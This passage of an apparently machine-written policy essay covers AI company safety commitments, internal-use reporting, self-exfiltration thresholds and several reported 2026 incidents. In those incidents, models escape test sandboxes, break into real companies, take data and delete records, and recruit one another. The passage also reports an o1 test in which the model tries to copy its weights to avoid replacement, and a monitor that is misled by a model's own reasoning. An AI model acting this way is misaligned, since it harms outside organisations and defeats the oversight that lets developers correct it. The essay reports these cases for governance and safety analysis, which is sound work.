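Only the European fines are large enough to matter much to the biggest companies. The European Commission can also fine a company that refuses its request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those measures would lose a company customers, but they would do little about a model used only inside the company.

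### What a useful report on internal use would contain

These laws depend heavily on what companies disclose in their reports, and the American laws largely leave that to the companies. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote a reporting template that would satisfy all three systems, and most of it goes beyond the legal minimum.

The template requires a company to assess, separately for rogue models and rogue people, whether they have the means to cause harm, a motive to do so and an opportunity to do it unnoticed. For people, the company would report how it vets staff, how many have access at each level, how many can use helpful-only models, and whether it logs what staff do. It would test whether models refuse clearly harmful requests from authorised staff, and whether its defences would stop an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

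The company would send a report within 14 days if a new internal model was riskier than anything it had released and seriously weakened the previous safety argument. Otherwise it would report every three months, partly to catch small changes that add up to a large one. Each report would include the best arguments against its own conclusions.

The template suits the rogue employee best. Vetting and access counts say little about a chief executive who has already passed every check and can change the access rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest some figures that could reveal more about the company as a whole, such as:

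- the share of the company's computing power for running models that goes to internal ones
- how long those models work without a human steering them
- how much of the code for training new models a human expert reviews

A sharp rise in the first two figures and a fall in the third might be the outside warning that Stix and colleagues thought would be missing. Charnock and colleagues caution that publishing such figures could also push competitors to speed up internal research, so they propose giving the detailed figures to regulators or auditors.

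Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports do not replace technical safeguards, and that the value of a report depends on whether regulators can judge it. A summary would not restrain anyone if an emergency management office filed it without expert analysis.

### When security and oversight conflict

The most serious objection to this disclosure is that it could make theft easier. RAND's methods against theft rely on limited access and compartmentalisation. A public account of who can use a model, and how the company monitors them, would help a spy or a rogue employee plan around the controls. A misbehaving model might read it too. But secrecy would also protect an executive who was misusing the model, since fewer people would be in a position to notice. A company can therefore refuse outside scrutiny on security grounds whether or not it is sincere.

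The usual reply is to disclose different information to different readers. Delaney and colleagues would publish a summary on rogue models but put the material on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators. Charnock and colleagues would give the public general descriptions, share the details with auditors bound by confidentiality agreements, and publish some of those details after a delay. Stix and colleagues would tell the public even less about internal models, partly to avoid encouraging a race. California already exempts internal-use summaries from its public records law and restricts them to officials who need to see them.

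This answers much of the security objection, because an overseer mainly needs to know who used the model, for what, and whether anyone got around the rules. It doesn't need the model file or the design of every alarm. Some of what it learns would help a thief, for instance in deciding whom to bribe, and an office holding several companies' reports would be an attractive target. But the risk is much smaller than that of publishing the same details.

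The reply is weaker on misuse by leaders. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company may fear what regulators will think of its practices, but argue that it benefits from finding problems early. That is true of a careless company, but not of leaders who are deliberately hiding something, because they benefit if nobody finds it and they choose what goes into the report. SB 53's rule against false statements gives them some reason for caution, though the fine is small and the attorney general would first have to learn that a statement was false.

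Someone inside the company therefore has to be able to compare the report with what is actually happening. Embedded evaluators, whom some companies began to admit in late 2026, could do this, and so could employees. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to show unredacted risk reports to all regular-clearance staff with a promise to show them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. It cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. A small group could not easily control 200 people, but the policy does not specify who chooses them.

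SB 53 protects some of these potential witnesses. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no rule. It must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and if a complaint accuses an officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53, but they have much less protection if they report something dangerous but legal.

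## February 2026: Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to hold back dangerous models until adequate safeguards were ready, even if its competitors went ahead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also interprets the earlier versions as applying regardless of what competitors did.

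On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped this commitment and published a complete rewrite, version 3.0.

The old promise had been fairly easy to keep until then, because Anthropic could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable expense. It had left the later levels mostly undefined, hoping that governments would help by the time it reached them. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally took those levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. The requirement would apply once a model could either substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching both abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company so severely that it amounted to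 a pause.

### What Anthropic put in its place

Under the old policy, one list of thresholds and safeguards had to serve as advice to the world, a framework for assessing risk and a target for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives each purpose its own section or document.

| | Up to version 2.2 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What would keep AI safe | Safeguards that Anthropic must have | Recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic cannot commit to following alone |
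| Anthropic's own targets | The same safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Account of the danger | Reports on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards met the standard | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| If safeguards are late | Pause | Delay only in some situations, which depend on competitors |

Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate the work of large research teams, developers across the industry be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including thieves backed by the leading states, could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. But RAND meant SL4 to stop most of those states' standard operations, not their top-priority ones, so even this demanding standard may be too weak. Anthropic would also let developers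 disregard any actor bound by the same credible safety rules, which assumes that a government willing to accept such rules would not also steal weights.

Anthropic does not commit itself to any particular level of security against states. It plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections and, once its models can automate research, to complete "moonshot" projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

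The Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Karnofsky expects the threat of embarrassment and poor performance reviews to motivate staff less than the threat of a halt to training, but he expects people to work harder on a goal they can reach. He compared this to running faster when you are chasing your own record than when you are chasing the world record.

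The early results are good, although Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. By April 2026 it had met its goal of launching moonshot security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals, but launching projects is only an early step towards security. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a better example. Anthropic had aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for discovering flaws. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but reported doing so in October, almost three months early. That goal concerns misuse by customers, not theft.

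Risk Reports cover more of the period before release than the old policy's reports on individual models did. They include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than the public ones, and at a minimum any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the review before internal deployment and the monitoring of internal use. It is fairly candid, claiming only that catastrophic harm from a model with severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

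If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and goes ahead partly because others would anyway, it has to say so in the report. It must also compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. This is a milder version of METR's escape clause. The company must still admit the danger, but it no longer has to try everything else first or tell state authorities that its own scaling is unsafe.

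### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, which are in an appendix. These are competitor-contingent commitments, which bind a company only if its competitors are in a certain position. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that meet the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and to delay until it can, for as long as it has a significant lead |
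| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

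None of these covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, although Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for the rewrite. The company also has no duty to delay when it can't tell what its competitors are doing, which will often be the case because companies keep most details of their security and their newest models secret.

Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks, and thought solving a coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He had considered a stricter rule, under which Anthropic would pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking a given precaution. He rejected it because it could force Anthropic into a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

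A competitor's carelessness is a better reason to relax safeguards against some dangers than others. If a rival loses or publishes an equally strong model, guarding Anthropic's own model achieves less, because a thief has an easier target. But a careless rival doesn't reduce the danger that an Anthropic executive secretly misuses one of the company's models. Controls on insiders also delay a company much less than a halt to training. Anthropic could therefore have made its strict standard for insiders unconditional without giving up its general argument, but it put that standard in the list for the industry.

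### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic and Karnofsky gave overlapping reasons, which fit together roughly as follows:

1. No company can secure its weights against the strongest states in the time available.
2. If a careful company pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
3. A lone pause would not persuade others to stop, because the company could not prove that the danger was high.
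4. A company that must halt if it finds danger is under pressure not to find it.
5. A unilateral promise to pause therefore costs a great deal, adds little safety and makes the company's own risk assessments less reliable.

The claim about security has good support. RAND had written in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and Karnofsky thought the necessary measures were incompatible with developing models quickly. But the security claim also weakens the claim about pace. Anthropic argues that it is better to have a careful developer at the frontier than only careless ones. But if a state can steal the careful developer's weights, each new model may also become available to someone with no safeguards. Continuing is still defensible if the thief would soon have had a similar model anyway, or if the careful company's safety research is valuable enough. Anthropic would need to argue for one of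 these, and its general point about competitors supports neither.

How much safety research is lost also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops training can still study its existing models, and would fall behind gradually. Anthropic's argument is strongest against a pause of years, which Karnofsky expected, and much weaker against one of weeks. In late 2026 Anthropic held back the pre-training of a new model to strengthen its security.

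Karnofsky wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like. When an assessment is this subjective, a company's wish for a particular answer can easily affect the result.

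Removing the penalty is one way to relieve this pressure. Another is to have an outside evaluator with nothing to lose from a pause do the measuring, as accountants do for company finances. In February Anthropic required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out important information. Karnofsky explained that nobody had much experience with such reviews, and that many potential reviewers had friends at Anthropic or might hope for donations from its staff. He admitted that the threshold should ideally have been lower.

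### The grey zone

Anthropic originally planned to protect its own model once it reached a dangerous threshold, then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. That requires convincing evidence, and a company in Karnofsky's grey zone has no convincing evidence that its model is either safe or dangerous.

His example is the weapons risk that led to ASL-3. After May 2025, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. But these tests don't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work with a model's help. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous, and the trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended.

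As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose everybody agrees that a model is safe if it raises a novice's chance of success by less than a tenth, and dangerous if it at least doubles it. Researchers run a trial and estimate that the model multiplies the chance by 1.5, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 2.5. The model could therefore be either safe or dangerous. A much larger trial would narrow the range, but by the time it finished, the company would be selling a different model.

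The grey zone did little harm at ASL-3, because Anthropic was able to assume the worst and put the safeguards in place. At the next level, the same caution would have meant halting training on evidence that persuaded nobody else. Karnofsky thought that halting in the political climate of early 2026 would look like raising a false alarm, and would help competitors raise money and recruit staff.

A critic can accept all this and draw the opposite conclusion. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before regulators let the company sell it, and it isn't enough that nobody has proved the medicine harmful. Karnofsky wants a similar system for AI, in which every developer must make the case for safety to somebody with the power to refuse, but he objects to one company applying the rule to itself. The grey zone is therefore as much a reason for governments to act before the evidence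 is conclusive as it is a reason for Anthropic not to act alone.

### A collective action problem, but perhaps not a prisoner's dilemma

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a worse result for the group. It argues that the overall danger depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may not reduce it. GovAI identifies this as the company's main justification. Karnofsky, however, sees the change primarily as a repair of design flaws. He doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he strongly denies that it is a prisoner's dilemma.

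In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that both stopped, so a binding agreement can make everybody better off. Karnofsky thinks this does not apply because some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

That reason doesn't settle the matter, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would see a pause as an opportunity too. What matters is how it ranks a joint pause against a joint race:

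| Outcome | Competitor in a prisoner's dilemma | Competitor that does not fear the danger |
|---|---|---|
| It races while Anthropic pauses | Best | Best |
| Both pause | Second | Third |
| Both race | Third | Second |
| It pauses while Anthropic races | Worst | Worst |

Competitors that fear the danger and competitors that don't will both race whatever Anthropic does, so an outsider cannot tell them apart by their behaviour. But those that fear it would accept a joint pause if they could check that Anthropic was keeping to it, while the others would refuse. Karnofsky presumably believes that some companies don't fear the danger, and he may well have good grounds, but he chose not to name them or explain further.

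If Karnofsky is right, the competitor-contingent commitments will rarely take effect, because they rely on competitors that would like to be careful. An unwilling company will stop only if somebody with authority over it forces it to. Anthropic says the best way to implement its recommendations is for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, which is consistent with this view. "Collective action problem" is still accurate in the broad sense that the danger is shared, but it suggests that the companies could solve it by agreeing among themselves, which Karnofsky doubts.

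A company's preferences can also change with its position. Karnofsky argues that others are more likely to support a pause backed by regulation if they do not expect to win without one, and that whoever is leading the race can most credibly propose a joint pause. Even a competitor that does not fear AI may prefer a joint pause to losing. This gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, but also to propose a pause while it is ahead. Karnofsky wrote that he would not want the company to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

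### The people who relied on the promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He calls the new policy a plan of action, "not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic who had heard that the policy was binding says he had been telling people for years that no company could keep out state hackers, and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirement before having to meet it. He says that employees dismissed this, and that some told him to defer to the company's security chief. Meanwhile, people who thought America had to build powerful AI before China were telling him that theft was not a serious obstacle, since Anthropic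 had committed to preventing it. If his account is right, the promise did some harm before anyone broke it, by making theft look like a problem that somebody was solving.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier defended the policy in public, replied that he had only been answering the charge that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He said the conditions were clear, and that whether the company might change them was a separate question. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. He also pointed out that a prediction market the two had set up on the question made no exception for a change of policy.

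The critic has the stronger argument. A company can reserve the right to improve its rules, but people who ask what it will do in a crisis want to know about its behaviour, not its current wording. In Anthropic's favour, the change was slow and public. Karnofsky had pushed for it since February 2025, and the company explained it at length before reaching the levels in question, instead of quietly reinterpreting the rules once it got there. That meets METR's original requirement that policy changes not be rushed or opaque. However, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, to some acclaim, one of the people working on the policy already wanted to replace it.

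The same critic thought the damage went beyond Anthropic. In his view, much of the AI safety community had put its talent into testing models and drafting conditional promises instead of pressing governments for immediate limits on computing power. "There are no ifs, there are also no thens," he wrote. Another commenter conceded that the critic's view of such policies had aged better than his own, though he disagreed with significant parts of the comment. Someone else defended METR's work as independent expertise that helps prevent AI from taking the world by surprise, a benefit that doesn't depend on any company keeping its word.

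### What other companies may learn

Other developers may conclude that they can drop a promise once it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky replies that the change taught them little, because he doesn't believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. He thought it better to admit this early, on principle, than at the last moment, which would teach them that promises lapse as soon as they are inconvenient. He gave the same reason for not keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke an escape clause. He expected that in an ambiguous case the company would invoke the clause and nobody would be alarmed.

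If he is right, the old promises were already weaker than they seemed, and the rewrite only made this visible. But companies keep public promises partly because they expect breaking them to damage their reputation, and that expectation depends on what happened to the last company that broke one. Anthropic's reputation survived well enough that competitors may expect little damage from breaking their own promises.

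Other companies could also copy the new format without putting in the effort. Karnofsky acknowledged that the text doesn't require a company to write a good Risk Report or an ambitious Roadmap, and that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He relies on outsiders to compare companies' reports, and on employees to take them seriously. This may work among the few companies that compete for such employees, but it is unlikely to help with a company that doesn't care.

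Mowshowitz thought regulators might dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk, or conclude that the matter can't be left to the companies. He considered both views mostly true. He also cites Peter Wildeford's harsher view that if Anthropic doesn't at least meet its own recommendations while it is in the lead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

### Moving thresholds

Anthropic's changelog also gives critics some reason to ask whether models have already passed the thresholds as companies first wrote them. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models able to replicate and survive by themselves. In October 2024 the company decided that the abilities it had first described did not need ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and released four more versions by July.

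Some of these later changes strengthened the policy, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers over outside review. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also said it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this creates no new duty.

Other changes redefined the dangers. Under version 3.0, the higher biological threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026, it has applied to models that can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. That requirement is harder to meet, but the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, which is easier, so it is unclear whether the threshold rose or fell overall.

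The threshold for automating AI research changed most. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of this doubling. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

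Suppose instead that computing power stops growing, and that AI tools raise the yearly gain from better methods from threefold to ninefold. Without the tools, progress would have been threefold, so AI has doubled its pace, but the total is the same ninefold as in a normal year before. This doesn't count under version 3.4, because progress must be double the fastest sustained rate ever reached without much help from AI, as well as double what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That is sensible for that purpose but less so for internal misuse or sabotage, because the models in the example would be doing much of the company's research, with all the access that requires.

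Even so, Anthropic soon met the revised threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the company's announcement of this in an amendment to its share prospectus, filed on 10 November. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

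In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. The public cannot check the November decision because Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, saying they might help competitors.

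This is modest evidence for Karnofsky's claim about pressure. Under the old policy, the nearest equivalent threshold would probably have required security against states or a pause, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep concluding that it hadn't quite reached it. Anthropic declared the new policy's threshold met based on a forecast. But the prospectus gave it another motive to do so, because a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding a known risk.

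The declaration also shows what Anthropic gave up, because less than nine months after dropping the promise, the company reached roughly the point at which it would have been hardest to keep. At that point, the new policy calls for the security projects, logs and tests described above, with outside review, and imposes a duty to delay only if competitors are in the right position. Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

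Anthropic's leaders were still concerned about the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers now need to slow down enough to steer safely and that the law should limit how fast AI can improve itself. He also stressed that Anthropic had admitted outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, so it had not given up unilateral commitments altogether. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) that the company's October Roadmap includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI research. The target date is about two months after the company declared that it had met its threshold.

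## 2023 to September 2026: models that could leave by themselves

In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that developers should find out whether their models could steal themselves. He listed seven related abilities that several projects had begun to measure, including finding security flaws, persuading people, planning over long periods and replicating without help. A model would probably need several of these at once to copy its own weights out of a company.

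An escape is close to irreversible. A developer that finds a fault in a model can normally retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computers. It would have to find the copy first, and by then there might be others. An escaped model might also become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving itself. Some escapes may be recoverable, since a large model needs expensive specialised chips, which limits where it could run undetected, but a developer couldn't count on that, especially if some people were willing to host the copy.

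### Being able to leave and trying to leave

Leike distinguished a model's ability to escape from its inclination to do so. A company can test ability fairly directly by telling a model to break out of a simulated environment and seeing how far it gets. Inclination is harder to measure because the model has to try without being asked, may do so only rarely, and may behave differently if it recognises a test. Inclination matters little for this danger until a model is able to escape. After that, the developer depends on the model never trying, or on catching it when it does.

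Some early evidence on whether models would try to escape came from tests of OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024, excerpted in Willison's *OpenAI o1 system card*. Testers let o1 find memos in which its developers described it as misaligned and planned to replace it. In 2 percent of cases, it tried to copy out what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model. The situation was contrived and the weights were fake, so the 2 percent figure is not an estimate of how often a model would try to escape in ordinary work.

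Still, a 2 percent rate would not be reassuring in a company that runs thousands of copies. If 100 copies each faced such a situation once and acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. This is a reason to base a commitment on ability, because a developer that waits for evidence of a bad inclination may first see it in a model that can already act on it.

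### From replication to automated research

The first policies dealt with escape fairly directly. Anthropic set a replication threshold, which it later turned into a checkpoint, and OpenAI made model autonomy a separate risk category in its first framework, in December 2023.

OpenAI moved away from this too. In April 2025 it sorted its categories into two groups, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement became "tracked" categories, with thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication became a "research" category, along with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The research group was for dangers that OpenAI did not yet understand well or could not test for properly. That is an honest reason, but it means that nothing OpenAI learns about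 replication triggers a safeguard until the company moves it to the tracked group.

The tracked categories cover some of the same risks. A model that can break into well-protected systems might also get past its developer's defences, and a model that can do AI research could improve itself after leaving. But a company has to design its safeguards to guard against the model itself, and those for cybersecurity might focus on customers who want help with hacking. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credited OpenAI with giving prominence to misaligned models in internal use, which the company's first framework had barely mentioned. It also objected that OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

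The wording in force in September 2026 differed a good deal between the three companies:

- **OpenAI** requires safeguards for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", in the April 2025 text that OpenAI was by then rewriting.
- **Google DeepMind** wrote in 2025 of the "misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", a passage that Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, quote. The phrase puts the blame on a human user, although the review that Google DeepMind requires before large-scale internal use could also consider what the model might do unprompted.
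- **Anthropic** has a threshold for automating AI research and another for models in high-stakes settings. The second concerns models that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive systems, where a misaligned model could do serious damage through sabotage. Reaching either threshold does not by itself oblige the company to stop.

### The "bare minimum" proposal

Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. Its contributors work at institutions including Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, and Fudan and Tsinghua universities in China. They started from a red line, proposed by an international group of scientists in 2024, that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and help. The participants tried to work out what approval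 would have to involve, and agreed on two thresholds with two recommendations each.

A developer reaches Threshold One when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. At that point, its staff should still understand in detail how the company trains its models and decides that they are safe. The company should also have tools to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unapproved purposes.

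If output is proportional to staff, laying off half the staff halves output, so a company crosses Threshold One when its agents more than double its output. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Taken at face value, that would mean Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the spring of 2026, since it would lose three-quarters of its output without the model. Staff estimates of their own productivity are not very reliable, but these would have to be too high by a factor of two to change the conclusion.

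AI agents cross Threshold Two if they could quickly, for instance within a year, improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions. By this point, Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their governments promptly about dangerous new abilities, including those of models used only internally. They also want developers to have security that can stop both well-resourced attackers and the models themselves from taking the weights.

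They define "little" computing power as less than 100 times what leading developers use to train a model, which is a very high limit for judging escapes. A copy running on stolen or rented machines would have a tiny fraction of that. A model could therefore cross Threshold Two inside a large company and still be unable to improve much after escaping. The definition fits theft by a state better, because a state might have enough computers to keep improving the model.

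Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the thresholds are not binding. They see them as goals for developers to meet in advance, because most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation. By that standard, a company that starts preparing when its tests detect the ability has started too late. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether rapid self-improvement of this kind will happen.

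### When the model already works inside

Some security against thieves, such as limits on outgoing data and isolated networks, also works against a model trying to leave. The developer also chooses what the model can reach, can record everything it does, and can often read its reasoning, none of which it can do with a thief.

Vetting, door locks and login keys do little against a model that tries to leave by itself, because they are meant to keep strangers out and the company has already given the model access to its systems. The model may read private code, run programs all night or help to write the monitoring software. A company can choose one of RAND's security levels by judging who is likely to want its weights, but if the attacker is its own model, the attacker becomes more skilled with each new version, and security that was sufficient for one version may not be for the next.

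Developers normally keep a model's weights on a separate computer from the one that runs the programs it writes. According to a commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, one computer usually holds the weights and produces the model's answers, a second passes messages back and forth, and a third runs the programs. A model that breaks out of the third computer has reached whatever that computer is connected to, which may include the internet, but it has not yet reached its own weights.

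That is reassuring about self-exfiltration but less so about other risks. A misaligned model could do harm from the third computer without moving its weights. It could also keep running unnoticed on the developer's own machines, which Clymer and colleagues call an unauthorised internal deployment. METR found that agents at four companies could plausibly start a small one, but the podcaster Rob Wiblin reports that the models were so bad at some of the necessary steps that they could not yet do meaningful damage.

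A condition on release comes too late to prevent self-exfiltration during development. A condition on internal use can require isolation and monitoring before that use begins, but it also has to cover testing, when developers often switch off safeguards to see what a model can do.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models began with a test of this sort. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI says it never meant to release. Models with reduced safeguards were attempting a difficult test of hacking ability, and many of their tasks may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

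The agents got out of their test environment to look for answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face lost a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, The Record reported, but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and published some private test data. The agents also used several accounts on other services without permission.

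OpenAI described this as extreme cheating on a test, and nothing it published suggests that the models were trying to get away. But they cooperated with each other without permission. Two outside investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others. One decided that an attack would be unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Low average rates of bad behaviour are less reassuring if agents can recruit each other, because the copies are then no longer independent.

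Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI and disclosed it on 16 July without naming the source. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into the servers, and the company connected the two events the next day. Agents had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant it was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts several such missed warnings.

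OpenAI already used a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of bad intentions on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company later calculated that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests, which it and Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet connection. The search missed another case, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

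| Model | What it did | Time before the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into Hugging Face and took data and credentials | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems | About 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared a name with its fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Up to 4 months |
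| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems, and got into a security company's database | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped | Up to 4 months |

Two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The two companies' delays are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's agents did far more and set off an alarm. But the delays suggest that a quieter intrusion can last until somebody looks for it.

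Anthropic at first called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because its prompts had told Claude that there was no internet access. It withdrew that judgement in September. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

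Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task or had tried to hide their actions. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic's pre-release testing had not predicted behaviour this serious. One of its new monitors also missed the Mythos 5 case because it classed the targets as simulated, based on the model's own reasoning.

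On 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which its testers had deliberately given it access. Meta also disclosed that a model had got into a real organisation during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

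### Whether any weights left

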